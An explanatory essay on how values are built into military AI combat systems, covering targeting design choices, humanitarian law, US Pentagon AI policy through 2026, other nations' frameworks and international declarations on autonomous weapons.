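# Building National and Global Values into Military AI Combat Systems

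## What does it mean to build a value into a weapon?

A military AI combat system is a weapon, or software that supports a weapon, that uses artificial intelligence to help find, identify, rank or attack targets. Armed forces want such systems because they can sort through more sensor data than any human staff, work faster than people, and operate where people cannot. Every such system also depends on decisions people made long before the fighting started about what counts as a target, how much certainty is enough, and whose safety comes first when not everyone can be safe. Governments, engineers and campaigners often call this building values into the machine, but people use the phrase in different senses, which causes some of the disagreement over military AI.

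### Who or what picks the target

With a remotely operated weapon, a person still chooses the target and fires, but from far away. Crews flew the American Predator drone from ground stations, watched its video and decided when to launch its missiles.

A decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets or actions and leaves the decision to a person. The best-known example is Maven, which the Pentagon started as a project to pick out objects in drone video. Bureau of AI's incident-database entry *Project Maven AI detection preceded a 2019 U.S. strike in Syria* summarises reporting by The Intercept and the monitoring group Airwars that Maven detected a vehicle carrying a farm worker and two friends, and a ground commander then called in an attack. The friends died and the farm worker lost an arm. In a later case, Maven recommended the site of a school in Minab, Iran, as a target,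 according to Bloomberg. A UN mission reported 157 deaths there and cited grounds to believe that the American airstrike was a war crime. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that the retired general David Petraeus believes a human made the final decision. The Pentagon had not published its inquiry by late October 2026, so the part that AI played remains unresolved.

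Once activated, an autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further human action. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends ships against incoming missiles, is an old and fairly uncontroversial example. RAND's *Considering Military Culture and Values When Adopting AI* (2020) lists its functions as detection, evaluation, tracking and engagement, which cover every step of an attack. Once the crew switches it on in automatic mode, it fires at whatever meets its criteria.

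The difference between a decision-support system and an autonomous weapon depends as much on how people use the system as on how it is built. An operator who approves every recommendation within seconds has turned a decision-support system into something close to an autonomous weapon. This worry is behind calls for meaningful human control, which means that people understand and influence a weapon enough to answer for what it does.

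### Seven places where a choice decides who gets hurt

Suppose a firm is building a drone that hunts for military trucks. Its image classifier learns from example pictures that people have to prepare. Schraagen (2024) explains in *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems* that someone usually marks the area in each picture and states what kind of object is there. A labeller who tags every pickup with men in the back as "military" has in effect decided that pickups carrying farm workers count as military.

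The list of target categories comes next. Widening it from "armoured vehicles" to "vehicles that supply the enemy" brings in many civilian drivers without changing the classifier. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026), citing more than a dozen current and former national security personnel, reports that changes under the Trump administration included broader target categories and a lower level of authorisation for lethal force. In software, a change like either of these can be made by editing one line.

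Someone has to set the confidence threshold. The classifier returns a score, say 0.83 for "military truck", and the threshold is the score at which the system raises an alert or acts. In a hypothetical example, 50 of the 1,000 trucks on a road are military. At a threshold of 0.9, the system correctly flags 40 military trucks and wrongly flags 10 civilian ones, so 80% of its flags are right. At 0.6, it flags 48 military trucks and 95 civilian ones, so about two-thirds of its flags are wrong. The lower threshold catches eight more military trucks, which may save soldiers on the designer's own side, but it also endangers the drivers of 85 more civilian trucks. A better classifier would reduce this trade-off, but someone would still have to choose the threshold.

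Limits on time and area are a blunter way to protect civilians, because they reduce how many the weapon encounters. A drone that may search a stretch of empty desert for ten minutes will meet few civilians, however crude its classifier. If the same drone searches a market town for six hours, every weakness in its labels and threshold has many more chances to cause a mistaken attack.

Radio links fail in war, often because the enemy jams them. Schraagen notes that AI can keep a machine working where jamming or deep water rules out remote control. The designer therefore has to decide what a drone does when it loses its signal: fly home, circle, ditch, or finish the attack. Finishing the attack may turn a remotely operated weapon into an autonomous one that nobody can call off.

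The operator's screen can show the system's score for an object, the age of the image, another possible identification of it and the distance to the nearest school, or it can show just a red box and a button. A person decides in both cases, but what the screen shows changes the decision they face.

Last, the designer chooses what the system records. Without a log of what the sensors detected and the operator approved, investigators may be unable to tell whether the system mislabelled a target or the operator misjudged it, and survivors have little evidence to support a claim. The American military rejected the Syrian farm worker's claim of harm and never released the results of a second review. Record-keeping also depends on an institution that wants the records. In *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, Turse (2026) reports that the Pentagon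 cut key civilian-protection staff, scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the work.

### What the law already demands

Designers make these choices under international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war and includes the Geneva Conventions and their protocols. Three of its rules bear on almost every choice.

Distinction is the legal duty to direct attacks only at fighters and military objects. Civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in the fighting.

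Proportionality is the legal ban on attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. It allows some civilian deaths, and whether an attack complies depends on what the attacker could foresee, not on how many people died.

Precautions are the feasible steps that the law requires attackers to take before and during an attack to spare civilians. They include checking that the target is what it appears to be, choosing a weapon or time that does less harm, and warning people when circumstances permit.

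Labels and target categories mostly affect distinction, while thresholds, time limits and screens also affect precautions. None of the seven choices clearly covers proportionality, because none involves weighing civilian deaths against military advantage.

### Values, norms and requirements

A value is something people consider worth protecting or promoting, such as life, dignity, loyalty or security. A norm is a rule of conduct that serves a value. A design requirement is a checkable property that a system must have.

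Landmines show how a value leads to a norm and then to a requirement. The value is civilian life. A norm that serves it might be that armies should not leave behind weapons that go on killing after the battle has moved elsewhere. The interim mine policy of the Department of War (2025), as the Pentagon now calls itself, turns this into a requirement that every activated mine destroy itself within 30 days of emplacement and carry a back-up feature that deactivates it if self-destruction fails. An inspector can test a sample of mines against that requirement. Nobody can test "respect for civilian life" in the same way, which is why methods such as value sensitive design exist to get from values to requirements. Setting a requirement also always involves choices, such as the 30-day limit here, when a ten-day limit would have protected more people.

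A nation's values are what the state wants its forces to protect and promote, usually putting its own soldiers and citizens first. When the Department of Defense loosened its mine rules in 2020, its *Landmine Policy* argued that doing without mines "irresponsibly risks American lives".

The military profession has its own values, which can conflict with the nation's. RAND names service, duty, courage and honour, and notes that the first users of gunpowder were called cowards for killing from a distance. When the Pentagon proposed a Distinguished Warfare Medal for drone pilots, combat veterans were outraged, and the department withdrew it. Technology that keeps soldiers out of danger serves the nation's wish to bring them home, but some of those soldiers think it devalues what they do.

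People usually use "the values of the international community" to mean what states have agreed to in treaties, even if some states haven't joined. The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty covers anti-personnel mines regardless of how long they are expected to last. According to Human Rights Watch (2020), the United States tried and failed to win an exception for self-destructing mines during the negotiations.

### "Guns don't kill people"

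According to the value-neutrality thesis, only the use of a technology can be good or bad, not the technology itself. If this is right, no value can be built into a weapon in any meaningful sense. The popular version is "Guns don't kill people, people kill people", and the philosopher Joseph Pitt has given a full defence of the thesis. As Miller reconstructs it in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, Pitt argues that if artefacts contain values in any sense worth arguing about, an observer must be able to identify those values from the artefacts. Since no observer can, he concludes that artefacts contain no values, or contain them only trivially.

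Pitt's example is the well-known story, which historians dispute, that the New York planner Robert Moses built low bridges over the Long Island parkways to keep buses, and with them black passengers, away from the beaches. Pitt notes that the drawings for such a bridge give its height among many other numbers, and that none of these numbers is the racism. For Pitt, values are endorsements that move people to act, and a bridge can't endorse anything.

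In *Can technology embody values?*, Kroes and van de Poel (2014) argue that an artefact embodies a value if its designers designed it for that value and its proper use promotes the value because of that design. A sea dike embodies safety because its designers meant it to protect people from floods and it does. A bread knife can kill, but it does not embody killing because nobody designed it for that. A pacemaker so badly made that it harms patients does not embody well-being, even if its designers intended it to.

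Miller instead disputes Pitt's premises. An object can embody a value without people noticing. The bars that divide a city bench into seats keep homeless people from lying down, but most passers-by never see their purpose. Often, however, an observer can identify the value. Under Miller's test, an artefact embodies a value if a function serves that value, the artefact needs certain physical features to perform the function well, and those features have no other reasonable justification.

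A weapon can also have a value built into it in a more modest sense. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021) points out that any technology used on a large scale makes some outcomes more likely and others less likely, and that in this sense none is neutral. This is hard to deny, but it does little to identify which value a given weapon carries.

### Two mines

A mine is a good test because it is about the simplest weapon that can attack without an operator present. Two anti-personnel mines might have the same charge and fuse but differ in how long they stay live. One stays live until someone steps on it or clears it. The other destroys itself within 30 days or, if that fails, goes dead when a component such as its battery runs out.

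Imagine that a soldier lays two landmines in separate fields on the same morning for the same reason, and only one has a timer that disables it. Two years later, a farmer ploughs each field. If the timer worked, only the farmer ploughing over the other mine is in danger. The soldier used both mines in the same way, so the difference comes from the design. Pitt, who holds that both mines are neutral and that the values belong to the army that lays them, could answer that the timer merely carries out what its designers wanted, and that the values remain in those people. That may be right, but Pitt and those who say weapons embody values would then differ mainly over the word "embody", because both accept that a design choice can determine who lives years after the mines are laid.

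Under Kroes and van de Poel's definition, the long-lived mine does not embody the harm of maiming farmers after the war, because its designers built it to stop soldiers. It only fails to embody the safety of civilians. Many people will find that too lenient for a weapon that so predictably stays dangerous after the war.

It is harder than it looks to say whether the self-destructing mine was designed for civilian safety. The Department of War gives two aims for such mines, a lower risk to its own forces and a lower risk to non-combatants, and credits the self-destruction and deactivation features with the second. Under Miller's test, the civilian purpose is less clear because the timer has another reasonable justification, since an army that expects to advance across its own minefield later would also want it.

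The timer's reliability is also disputed. The Department of Defense put the chance that an American mine remains active after its set period at 6 in 1 million. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, objects that the stocks date from 1997 at the latest and that their failure rates are unpredictable and often unknown. The official figure deserves some caution because it comes from the department itself and mines do not become more reliable with age.

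Even a perfect self-destruct timer protects no one until it runs out. Human Rights Watch notes that self-destructing mines are no better than others at distinguishing civilians from combatants. The safety feature is also itself an explosion. The Quaker lobby group FCNL cites weapons experts who reported in March 2026 that the United States had scattered anti-tank mines over a village near Shiraz, Iran; self-destruction can set such mines off hours or days after they land. At most, then, a self-destructing mine embodies the safety of civilians after a certain date. It does not embody distinction between civilians and combatants, and Amnesty International USA's *Reversal of U.S. Landmine Ban Endangers Civilians and Undermines Human Rights Globally* (2025) calls anti-personnel mines inherently indiscriminate.

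How much good the timer does also depends on the rules for using the mine. The 2025 policy sets no express geographic limits on the use of self-destructing mines and lets combatant commanders, the officers who run American operations in each region, approve it. The policy changed the number of civilians who may find themselves near one of these mines without changing the mines themselves.

### Three senses of "built-in"

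People who speak of built-in values may mean what the designers set out to protect, as shown in requirements, memos and interviews. They may mean the values visible in the system's behaviour, such as whom it spares and whom it endangers over many trials or strikes, whatever anybody intended. Or they may mean a rule, weight or list in the software that represents what is worth protecting and that the program uses as it runs. Examples include a table of hospitals and the rule set of an ethical governor, a component that checks a proposed use of force and blocks it if it breaks a rule.

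The self-destructing mine destroys itself after 30 days at least partly because its designers were concerned about civilians, but nothing inside the mine represents a civilian. Similarly, the truck-hunting drone is cautious in what it flags, but its program expresses that caution only as a number, the threshold of 0.9.

Any of the three can be present without the others. A mine's designers may mean well in giving it a timer to disarm it, but the mine can still kill if the timer fails. Gabriel and Ghazavi describe facial analysis software that tended to perform poorly for women and for people who are not white, though nobody need have intended that behaviour. Similarly, a target classifier trained mostly on pictures from one country could misjudge trucks in another. A drone may check every target against its table of hospitals, as its code requires, and still hit a clinic that opened after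 the table was last updated.

Documents can establish what values guided the designers, but only tests and records of use can establish how the system behaves. Finding a value represented in the system requires inspecting its internal workings. A mine contains no such representation, but Gabriel and Ghazavi argue that AI systems can carry a richer set of values than simple artefacts because they respond to their surroundings in many more ways. In hand-written code, an engineer can point to the line that protects hospitals. A deep neural network, Schraagen notes, computes with tens of millions of parameters that no human can follow. Pitt's demand to see the value is therefore hard to meet in practice. The network may reliably withhold fire near hospitals, but its designers may be unable to say which part of it produces that behaviour or whether it will do the same in the next town.

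## What values have nations set down for their military AI?

Most large military powers have published documents on the values their AI is supposed to respect. Some of these documents are orders and others are advice or diplomatic statements, but they use the same few terms: lawful, responsible, reliable, traceable, under human control. The United States published an early list in 2020, and its allies' lists closely resemble it. In 2026 the United States moved further from that list than its allies have.

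### The American rules up to 2023

On 24 February 2020, the Pentagon adopted five principles requiring its AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable (Lopez, 2020, *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics*). "Responsible" means that personnel use appropriate judgement and care and remain answerable for the system. "Equitable" means that the department takes deliberate steps against unintended bias. "Traceable" means that the relevant staff can understand and audit the system's data, methods and documentation. "Reliable" means that the system has well-defined uses and is tested for them throughout its working life. "Governable" means that people can detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off.

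Only some of these principles are specific enough for an engineer to build from. An off switch is easy to check, but "minimise unintended bias" is much harder to apply to the truck-hunting drone. The principle doesn't specify whether the drone's classifier should make mistakes about farmers' pickups equally often in every region or make as few mistakes as possible overall, and the two goals may require different training data.

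None of the five principles is specific to war. They don't mention life, dignity, mercy or courage, and a bank could adopt the same five for its lending software. The department reasoned that the Constitution and the law of war already settle what its forces must protect, so the principles need only deal with what is new about AI. That is reasonable as long as something other than the principles makes the machine follow the law.

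In May 2021 the deputy secretary of defense, Kathleen Hicks, reaffirmed the five principles, which assign no tasks themselves, and added six tenets for carrying them out. The tenets cover governance, troops' trust in the systems they use, the product and acquisition life cycle, the validation of requirements, a wider ecosystem of partners, and the workforce. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by Congress's audit office, a plan called the Pathway then divided the tenets into 64 lines of effort in 2022 and assigned them to particular offices. The tenets add no new values. Requirements validation comes closest to design, because officers decide at that stage what a system must be able to do.

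Directive 3000.09, the department's order on autonomy in weapon systems, governs whether a particular weapon may go ahead. The department issued it in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and that senior officials approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The 2023 version also requires AI in weapons to be consistent with the five principles. The directive binds the department's staff, but the department can rewrite it.

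The directive may be satisfied by a person who switched the weapon on and understood what it would do. People often believe that it requires a human in the loop, meaning someone who approves each attack. An American colonel responsible for counter-drone requirements said so publicly in 2021, and CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* calls him "simply wrong". CSIS was writing about the 2012 version, but the 2023 revision kept the phrase about appropriate judgement. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, an unnamed defence official still claims that under the directive an operator "has always been in the loop". Someone who relies on that assurance will expect a person to approve every shot, which the directive does not require.

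The appropriate level of judgement has never been clearly defined. DefenseScoop (2026) adds that the Pentagon has disclosed little about which weapons have been through the review, so outsiders cannot work out the standard from past cases. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revised directive an inadequate response to the ethical and legal risks.

### "Imperfect alignment"

The Department of War (2026) changed direction with an AI strategy that its secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed on 9 January. Hegseth wants an "AI-first" force. One of the strategy's seven leading projects is to build AI agents for everything from campaign planning to the kill chain, the steps from finding a target to striking it. Suppliers must be able to deliver their newest models within 30 days of public release, and a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly may waive any requirement not set by statute.

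In the passage on speed, Hegseth writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In AI research, alignment means getting a system to pursue what people intend. On that reading, Hegseth accepts that some military AI will do things nobody wanted, because fielding it late would be worse. But the memorandum does not define the word, and elsewhere uses "aligned" and "aligns" to mean matching policy. Hegseth may have meant partly that offices should not wait until they all agree. The order that directly follows, to measure how fast systems are deployed, fits either reading.

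A later passage redefines "responsible AI". Hegseth writes that diversity, equity and inclusion and "social ideology" have no place in the department, so it must not use models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with objectively truthful answers. It must also use models free of supplier restrictions on lawful military use, and its contracts must permit "any lawful use". The department's chief digital and AI officer was to set benchmarks for "model objectivity" within 90 days and make them a primary criterion for buying models.

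It is easy to imagine an objectivity benchmark for questions with a right answer, such as a missile's range. But a critic quoted in R Street Institute's *Tech leader* asks what objectivity would mean when a model assesses an adversary's intentions or recommends which targets to prioritize. Those answers depend partly on what the person asking wants to protect, as does the choice of a confidence threshold. If a model puts targets near a hospital at the bottom of its list, one official could call that ideological tuning and another a legal precaution, and the memorandum contains no test for telling the two apart.

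The 90 days ran out on 9 April 2026, and there is no sign that the department has published the benchmarks. GAO's summary of the strategy, written six months after the deadline, mentions objectivity as a buying criterion but cites no benchmark for it. ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek Proposals for AI Evaluation Harness & Benchmark Framework* describes a related call in early 2026 for software to connect to AI models and measure their performance against benchmarks. That software would run the tests, but somebody would still have to decide which answers count as objective. The department may have written benchmarks and kept them internal, in which case suppliers' critics, allied governments and most of Congress cannot see what it counts as ideology.

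### What happened to the 2020 principles

Hegseth's memorandum did not repeal the five principles. It ordered the chief digital and AI officer to align all existing AI guidance with the new strategy, and in October GAO still described responsible AI as the department's way of implementing the principles. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) notes that the strategy omits ethics but does not explicitly withdraw the earlier preference for human control, and says commanders may interpret this differently or ignore it.

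President Trump took the change further on 5 June. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) promises to speed up military AI "in line with American values". It spells out mostly constitutional values: civil liberties, privacy, free speech and an unbroken chain of command. It also mentions protecting American troops and reducing harm to civilians. Agencies may not develop or use AI to "embed ideological bias", but they must make sure that their AI is steerable, meaning, in the memorandum's definition, that its internal behaviour can be shaped towards given objectives. So the government wants to tune its own models, but objects to tuning by others and to some of the previous administration's aims.

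The same memorandum replaced a Biden-era one that, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates". It also gave the department 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09. Small Wars Journal (2026) suggested the update might lower the thresholds for human judgement on non-lethal or lower-risk systems. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argued for a limited revision of the definitions.

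Some members of Congress want to bind the department to the older rules by law. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced S.4697, the U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), on 8 June. It would require AI in weapons to be consistent with the five principles and the Pathway "as in effect on January 1, 2025", nearly three weeks before Trump returned to office. Later changes to the principles would not alter this requirement. The department would also have to publish any revision 30 days before it took effect. The waiver board could not waive these requirements, because they would be set by statute.

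Schiff's bill is more specific about design than any of the American texts it builds on. A weapon would have to finish its attack within a set time and area and against a set group of targets, or stop until people had reassessed the attack. An unmanned weapon that lost its radio link could attack only targets an authorised operator had already selected. Weapons would also have to record their target data, decision logic and operators' actions. A named commander would answer for each attack or class of attacks, however much the AI had contributed. The bill also covers software that only recommends or ranks targets as part of a weapon system, which Directive 3000.09 mostly leaves to ordinary review.

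LegiScan's *Comments* (2026) lists a single sponsor for the bill and no action since its referral to the Senate Armed Services Committee on the day it was introduced. The bill will lapse unless it passes by 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends.

Two days after Schiff introduced it, the committee finished its own draft of the annual defence bill. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft mainly follows a rival bill by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed and includes large parts of another by Mark Kelly. The Republican majority accepted this language. The draft would require supervision, a way to intervene, manual control as a fail-safe and records of how the system picked its targets. It would also ban AI from any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. But the committee also urged the department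 to "maximize uses" of autonomous technology, so both parties backed more autonomy as well as more rules for it. In July, Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reported on a separate House bill that would have humans make the final decision whenever American forces use lethal force, which is much closer to what many people wrongly think the directive already requires.

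### Was the 2026 change a good idea?

Caution may also lead to deaths if an AI system waiting for approval would find missile launchers sooner, or tell a barracks from a school better than exhausted staff can. The White House makes a version of this argument when it credits AI with precise operations that reduce civilian harm and blames earlier governments for "undue bureaucracy". Rivals are also developing military AI. The Republican senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS that a policy on this technology may be out of date six months after it is written, and that the United States must be able to respond to what its adversaries bring to battle.

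Commanders need accurate information, so a model tuned to shade its answers to avoid offence is dangerous, whatever the politics behind the tuning. Supporters can add that the change left the law of war in place. Even Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 directive as a Pentagon official under President Biden, told NOTUS that he was not especially worried about another update because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons.

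Critics answer that the strategy leaves out half of what should be measured. Hegseth ordered metrics for deployment speed, use and effect on the mission, but none for mistaken attacks. The Department of War text uses the word "civilian" once, to refer to the department's own employees. The Arms Control Association notes that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office that tests weapons under realistic conditions by two-thirds. That weakens the case for Horowitz's trust that the military wants reliable weapons, since testing is how it finds out whether they are reliable. Critics at a hearing in Washington in September warned that AI targeting may move too fast for people to check, as reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). They fear cases like the American strike on the school in Minab. NOTUS reports that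 the school was labelled as a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. A slower check might have corrected that label, which a newer model delivered within 30 days would not necessarily have done.

Both sides say they want AI in soldiers' hands quickly. The 2022 Pathway justified responsible AI partly by arguing that trust speeds adoption, because troops will not rely on tools they doubt. Hegseth treats many of the same reviews as obstacles to adoption. Neither his memorandum nor the president's gives a figure for the delay caused by ethical review or names a useful weapon that it held up. Without that evidence, the case for accepting imperfect alignment is weak, though the case for removing bureaucracy in general is fairly good. People living near the targets would bear much of the risk, but they had no part in the decision to accept it.

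### How other countries put it

NATO's members agreed on six principles in October 2021 and kept them when they revised the alliance's AI strategy in July 2024. The principles closely resemble the American list, differing mainly in making lawfulness a separate principle and adding explainability to traceability. They are political commitments that each member carries out nationally.

Britain went further in making its values binding. The Ministry of Defence published five principles in 2022, and in November 2024 it issued JSP 936, a directive on dependable AI that its staff must follow. Teams have to assess ethical risks throughout a system's life, and senior officers answer for AI in their part of the ministry.

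Australia's *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (2021) came out of a 2019 workshop and was offered as a method rather than as government policy. It replaces principles with questions, such as who is responsible for the AI and how its actions are recorded, and supplies a checklist, a risk matrix and a fuller assurance plan for riskier projects. India's armed forces launched a framework for evaluating trustworthy AI in October 2024. In June 2025, Japan's defence ministry issued guidelines for research and development that sort equipment by risk and require legal, policy and technical reviews for high-risk equipment.

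France's defence ethics committee only advises the minister, but its 2021 opinion on autonomy in lethal weapons supports a limit the government had already set. China and Russia have mostly set out their views in papers for other governments. Such papers show how a state wants others to see it but are weaker evidence of what its engineers must do.

| Text | Values named | What it asks of a design | Does it bind? | Date |
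|---|---|---|---|---|
| US AI principles | Responsibility, equity, traceability, reliability, governability | Defined uses, testing, audit, a way to switch off | Department policy, not statute | 2020 |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Human judgement, lawfulness, safety | Room for human judgement; senior review | Yes, inside the department | 2012; revised 2023; update ordered 2026 |
| US AI strategy (Department of War) | Speed, lethality, objectivity | Fast model updates; no ideological "tuning" | Yes, inside the department | January 2026 |
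| NATO principles | Lawfulness, accountability, explainability, reliability, governability, bias mitigation | Human-machine interaction suited to the use; deactivation | Political commitment | 2021; strategy revised 2024 |
| UK principles and JSP 936 | Human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, reliability | Ethical risk assessment through life | Yes, inside the ministry | 2022 and 2024 |
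| France, ethics committee | Human command, lawfulness, military ethics | No full autonomy in lethal weapons | Advice to the minister | 2021 |
| Australia, ethical AI method | Responsibility, governance, trust, law, traceability | Checklist, risk matrix, assurance plan | No | 2021 |
| Japan, R&D guidelines | Lawfulness, human responsibility, fairness, transparency, safety | Risk sorting and reviews; human involvement | Guidance for the ministry's R&D | 2025 |
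| India, evaluation framework | Reliability, safety, transparency, fairness, privacy | Evaluation against these criteria | Guidance for the armed forces | 2024 |
| China, position papers | Prudence, human control, common values of humanity | Ability to stop; no indiscriminate effects | No | 2021 and 2022 |
| Russia, statements to the UN | Lawfulness, human control, state discretion | Human control in a form each state chooses | No | 2024 |

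### One vocabulary, several countries

Most rows in the table would be hard to match to their countries without the first column. Any army wants responsibility and reliability from its equipment, which is largely why every country can endorse them. National values show more clearly where a text prohibits something or puts one value ahead of another.

The United States, Britain and NATO all use some form of the word "appropriate" in their policies on human control. Britain asks for "context-appropriate human involvement", which may mean that a person approves each shot in a city but only sets limits beforehand at sea. This flexibility is sensible, but it also lets each ministry decide afterwards that whatever it did was appropriate. *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro, 2026) calls the framework for such weapons contested and incomplete.

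France has a firmer rule, rejecting fully autonomous lethal weapons but accepting ones with some autonomy under human command. The ethics committee's reasons include the law of war and the chain of command, because a machine that could set its own mission would break the line of authority from the elected government down to the weapon. The White House also appeals to the chain of command, but mainly to keep companies from disabling or altering AI that troops depend on.

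China also calls for human control in its papers, but in its 2022 paper for UN talks it defines unacceptable autonomous weapons so narrowly that few real weapons would qualify. Such a weapon is lethal, acts without human control from start to finish, cannot be stopped once started, kills indiscriminately and can evolve beyond what people expect. If a weapon must have all five features to count, an off switch might be enough to exclude it. Russia accepts that people should control weapons but insists that each state choose how.

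The January memorandum differs from most of the other texts on fairness. NATO, Britain, India and Japan all include fairness or the reduction of bias, as the American principles of 2020 did. Hegseth's attack on "equity" does not have to apply to those principles. A classifier that misjudges foreign trucks because of its training pictures is inaccurate, and even an officer with no interest in social justice would want it fixed. But staff ordered to remove ideology may not distinguish that kind of bias from the kind Hegseth objects to. China's 2021 paper is concerned instead with fairness between states, and urges them not to seek absolute military advantage through AI.

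Every country in the table wants military AI soon, and some have set dates. In its 2025 defence review, Britain promised a "digital targeting web", a network linking sensors to weapons, for 2027. China calls for prudence abroad while its armed forces prepare for what they call intelligentised warfare. The American memorandum is unusual because it ranks safety and ambition in writing. The other countries' documents list both without ranking them, so officials have to work out which takes priority when a deadline arrives.

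## Which values do nations share, and where does agreement stop?

"Global values" for military AI come from treaties, custom, and declarations, and some of these commit a government far more than others.

A treaty binds the states that join it. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions that spells out distinction, proportionality and precautions has more than 170 members, but the United States, India, Israel and Türkiye have not joined. Customary law consists of rules that states generally follow because they believe the law requires it, and it can bind states that never joined a treaty containing the same rules. The United States accepts distinction and proportionality on this basis. A declaration creates no legal duty, so states can agree to it quickly and abandon it easily.

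On paper, then, protecting civilians is among the most widely shared values. In the UN talks on autonomous weapons, governments accept that no one may aim such a weapon at civilians, but they disagree about whether a machine may pick the target even when the target is a soldier. No treaty specifically answers that question.

### The Martens clause

Some opponents of autonomous weapons appeal to the Martens clause, a compromise from 1899. Delegates at a peace conference in The Hague could not agree whether civilians who took up arms against an occupying army were lawful fighters. The Russian delegate Fyodor Martens proposed that people should keep some protection in cases the new treaty did not cover. Under the clause's modern wording, they remain protected by established custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Several later treaties repeat the clause,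 as does GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the UN talks.

Lawyers disagree about the clause's legal effect. Some read it as a reminder that customary law still applies where no treaty does. Others use it to interpret unclear rules, preferring the more humane meaning. A few treat humanity and public conscience as sources of law in their own right, and only on this reading could a weapon be illegal for offending them when no treaty or custom forbids it.

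Human Rights Watch argued in 2018 that fully autonomous weapons fail the test set by the Martens Clause. It reasoned that no treaty deals specifically with these weapons, that a machine cannot feel the compassion that sometimes stops a soldier from killing, and that polls showed public opposition, which scientists and many governments shared. Opponents reply that the clause only fills gaps in the law, and that there is no gap because the law of war already applies to every weapon.

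The International Court of Justice considered a similar question about nuclear weapons in 1996. Britain argued that the Martens Clause did not itself make a weapon illegal and that critics had to point to a specific rule of customary law. The judges called the clause an effective way to deal with fast-changing military technology, but they did not use it to declare nuclear weapons illegal in all circumstances. Nuclear weapons would have been a strong candidate for such a ban, so the opinion is evidence against the view that public conscience can ban a weapon without a treaty, though it does not rule that view out.

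The clause has a better record as a reason for making new law. In 1995 states banned blinding laser weapons before they came into wide use, and supporters of the ban appealed to public conscience, but the ban itself came from a new protocol that states negotiated and joined. The clause is also of little use to engineers, who cannot test a weapon against the public conscience. Much of its appeal in this debate comes from the idea that it offends human dignity for a machine to choose to kill someone, and people can accept or reject that idea without the clause.

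### Declarations, summits and votes

Most talks on autonomous weapons have taken place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), informal meetings began in 2014 and a formal Group of Governmental Experts took over in 2017. The group adopts its reports by consensus, so any party can block one.

In 2019 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons endorsed eleven guiding principles. Under these principles, international humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons, and people remain responsible because accountability cannot pass to a machine. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (Work, 2021) highlights the agreement that "human responsibility" for the use of force "must be retained". This usefully commits states to keeping a person accountable, but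 a commander can be responsible for a weapon without being able to stop it.

Other shared texts came from outside the Convention. The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. The Netherlands and South Korea started REAIM, a separate series of summits on responsible AI in the military domain.

| Text | What it supports | Who joined | Who stayed out |
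|---|---|---|---|
| Guiding principles, Geneva, 2019 | Existing law; human responsibility | All parties to the Convention | No party |
| REAIM call to action, The Hague, 2023 | Responsible use; human responsibility | About 60 states, including the US and China | Israel; Russia had no invitation |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Testing, training, less bias, a way to deactivate | Nearly 60 states, mostly US allies and partners | China, Russia, India |
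| REAIM blueprint, Seoul, 2024 | Human involvement, including in nuclear decisions | About 60 states, including the US | China |
| REAIM pathways to action, A Coruña, 2026 | Practical steps for responsible use | 35 of the 85 states attending | The US and China |

States can drop the most contentious commitment from even a short declaration as they seek wider support for it. An early version of the Political Declaration called for human control over actions critical to nuclear weapons decisions, but the version that states began endorsing in November 2023 omitted this. The Seoul blueprint included a similar commitment in 2024, but China did not endorse it.

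The drop in signatures in 2026 may reflect politics more than values. No state announced in A Coruña that it now opposed responsible AI. Still, the United States had supported the two earlier summit texts, and its absence from the 2026 signatories is consistent with the change in its national policy that January.

The 2023 summit also produced a Global Commission of 17 commissioners and a chair, the former South Korean foreign minister Byung-se Yun. Its report, GC REAIM's *Responsible by Design* (2025), recommends building legal and ethical compliance into a system from the earliest stage of development, and into the armed forces that use it. It also proposes red lines on AI in nuclear decisions. The commissioners came from several continents but spoke for themselves. Ministries from Britain, Kenya, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea and Spain commented on drafts, but the acknowledgements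 list no comments from the American, Chinese or Russian governments.

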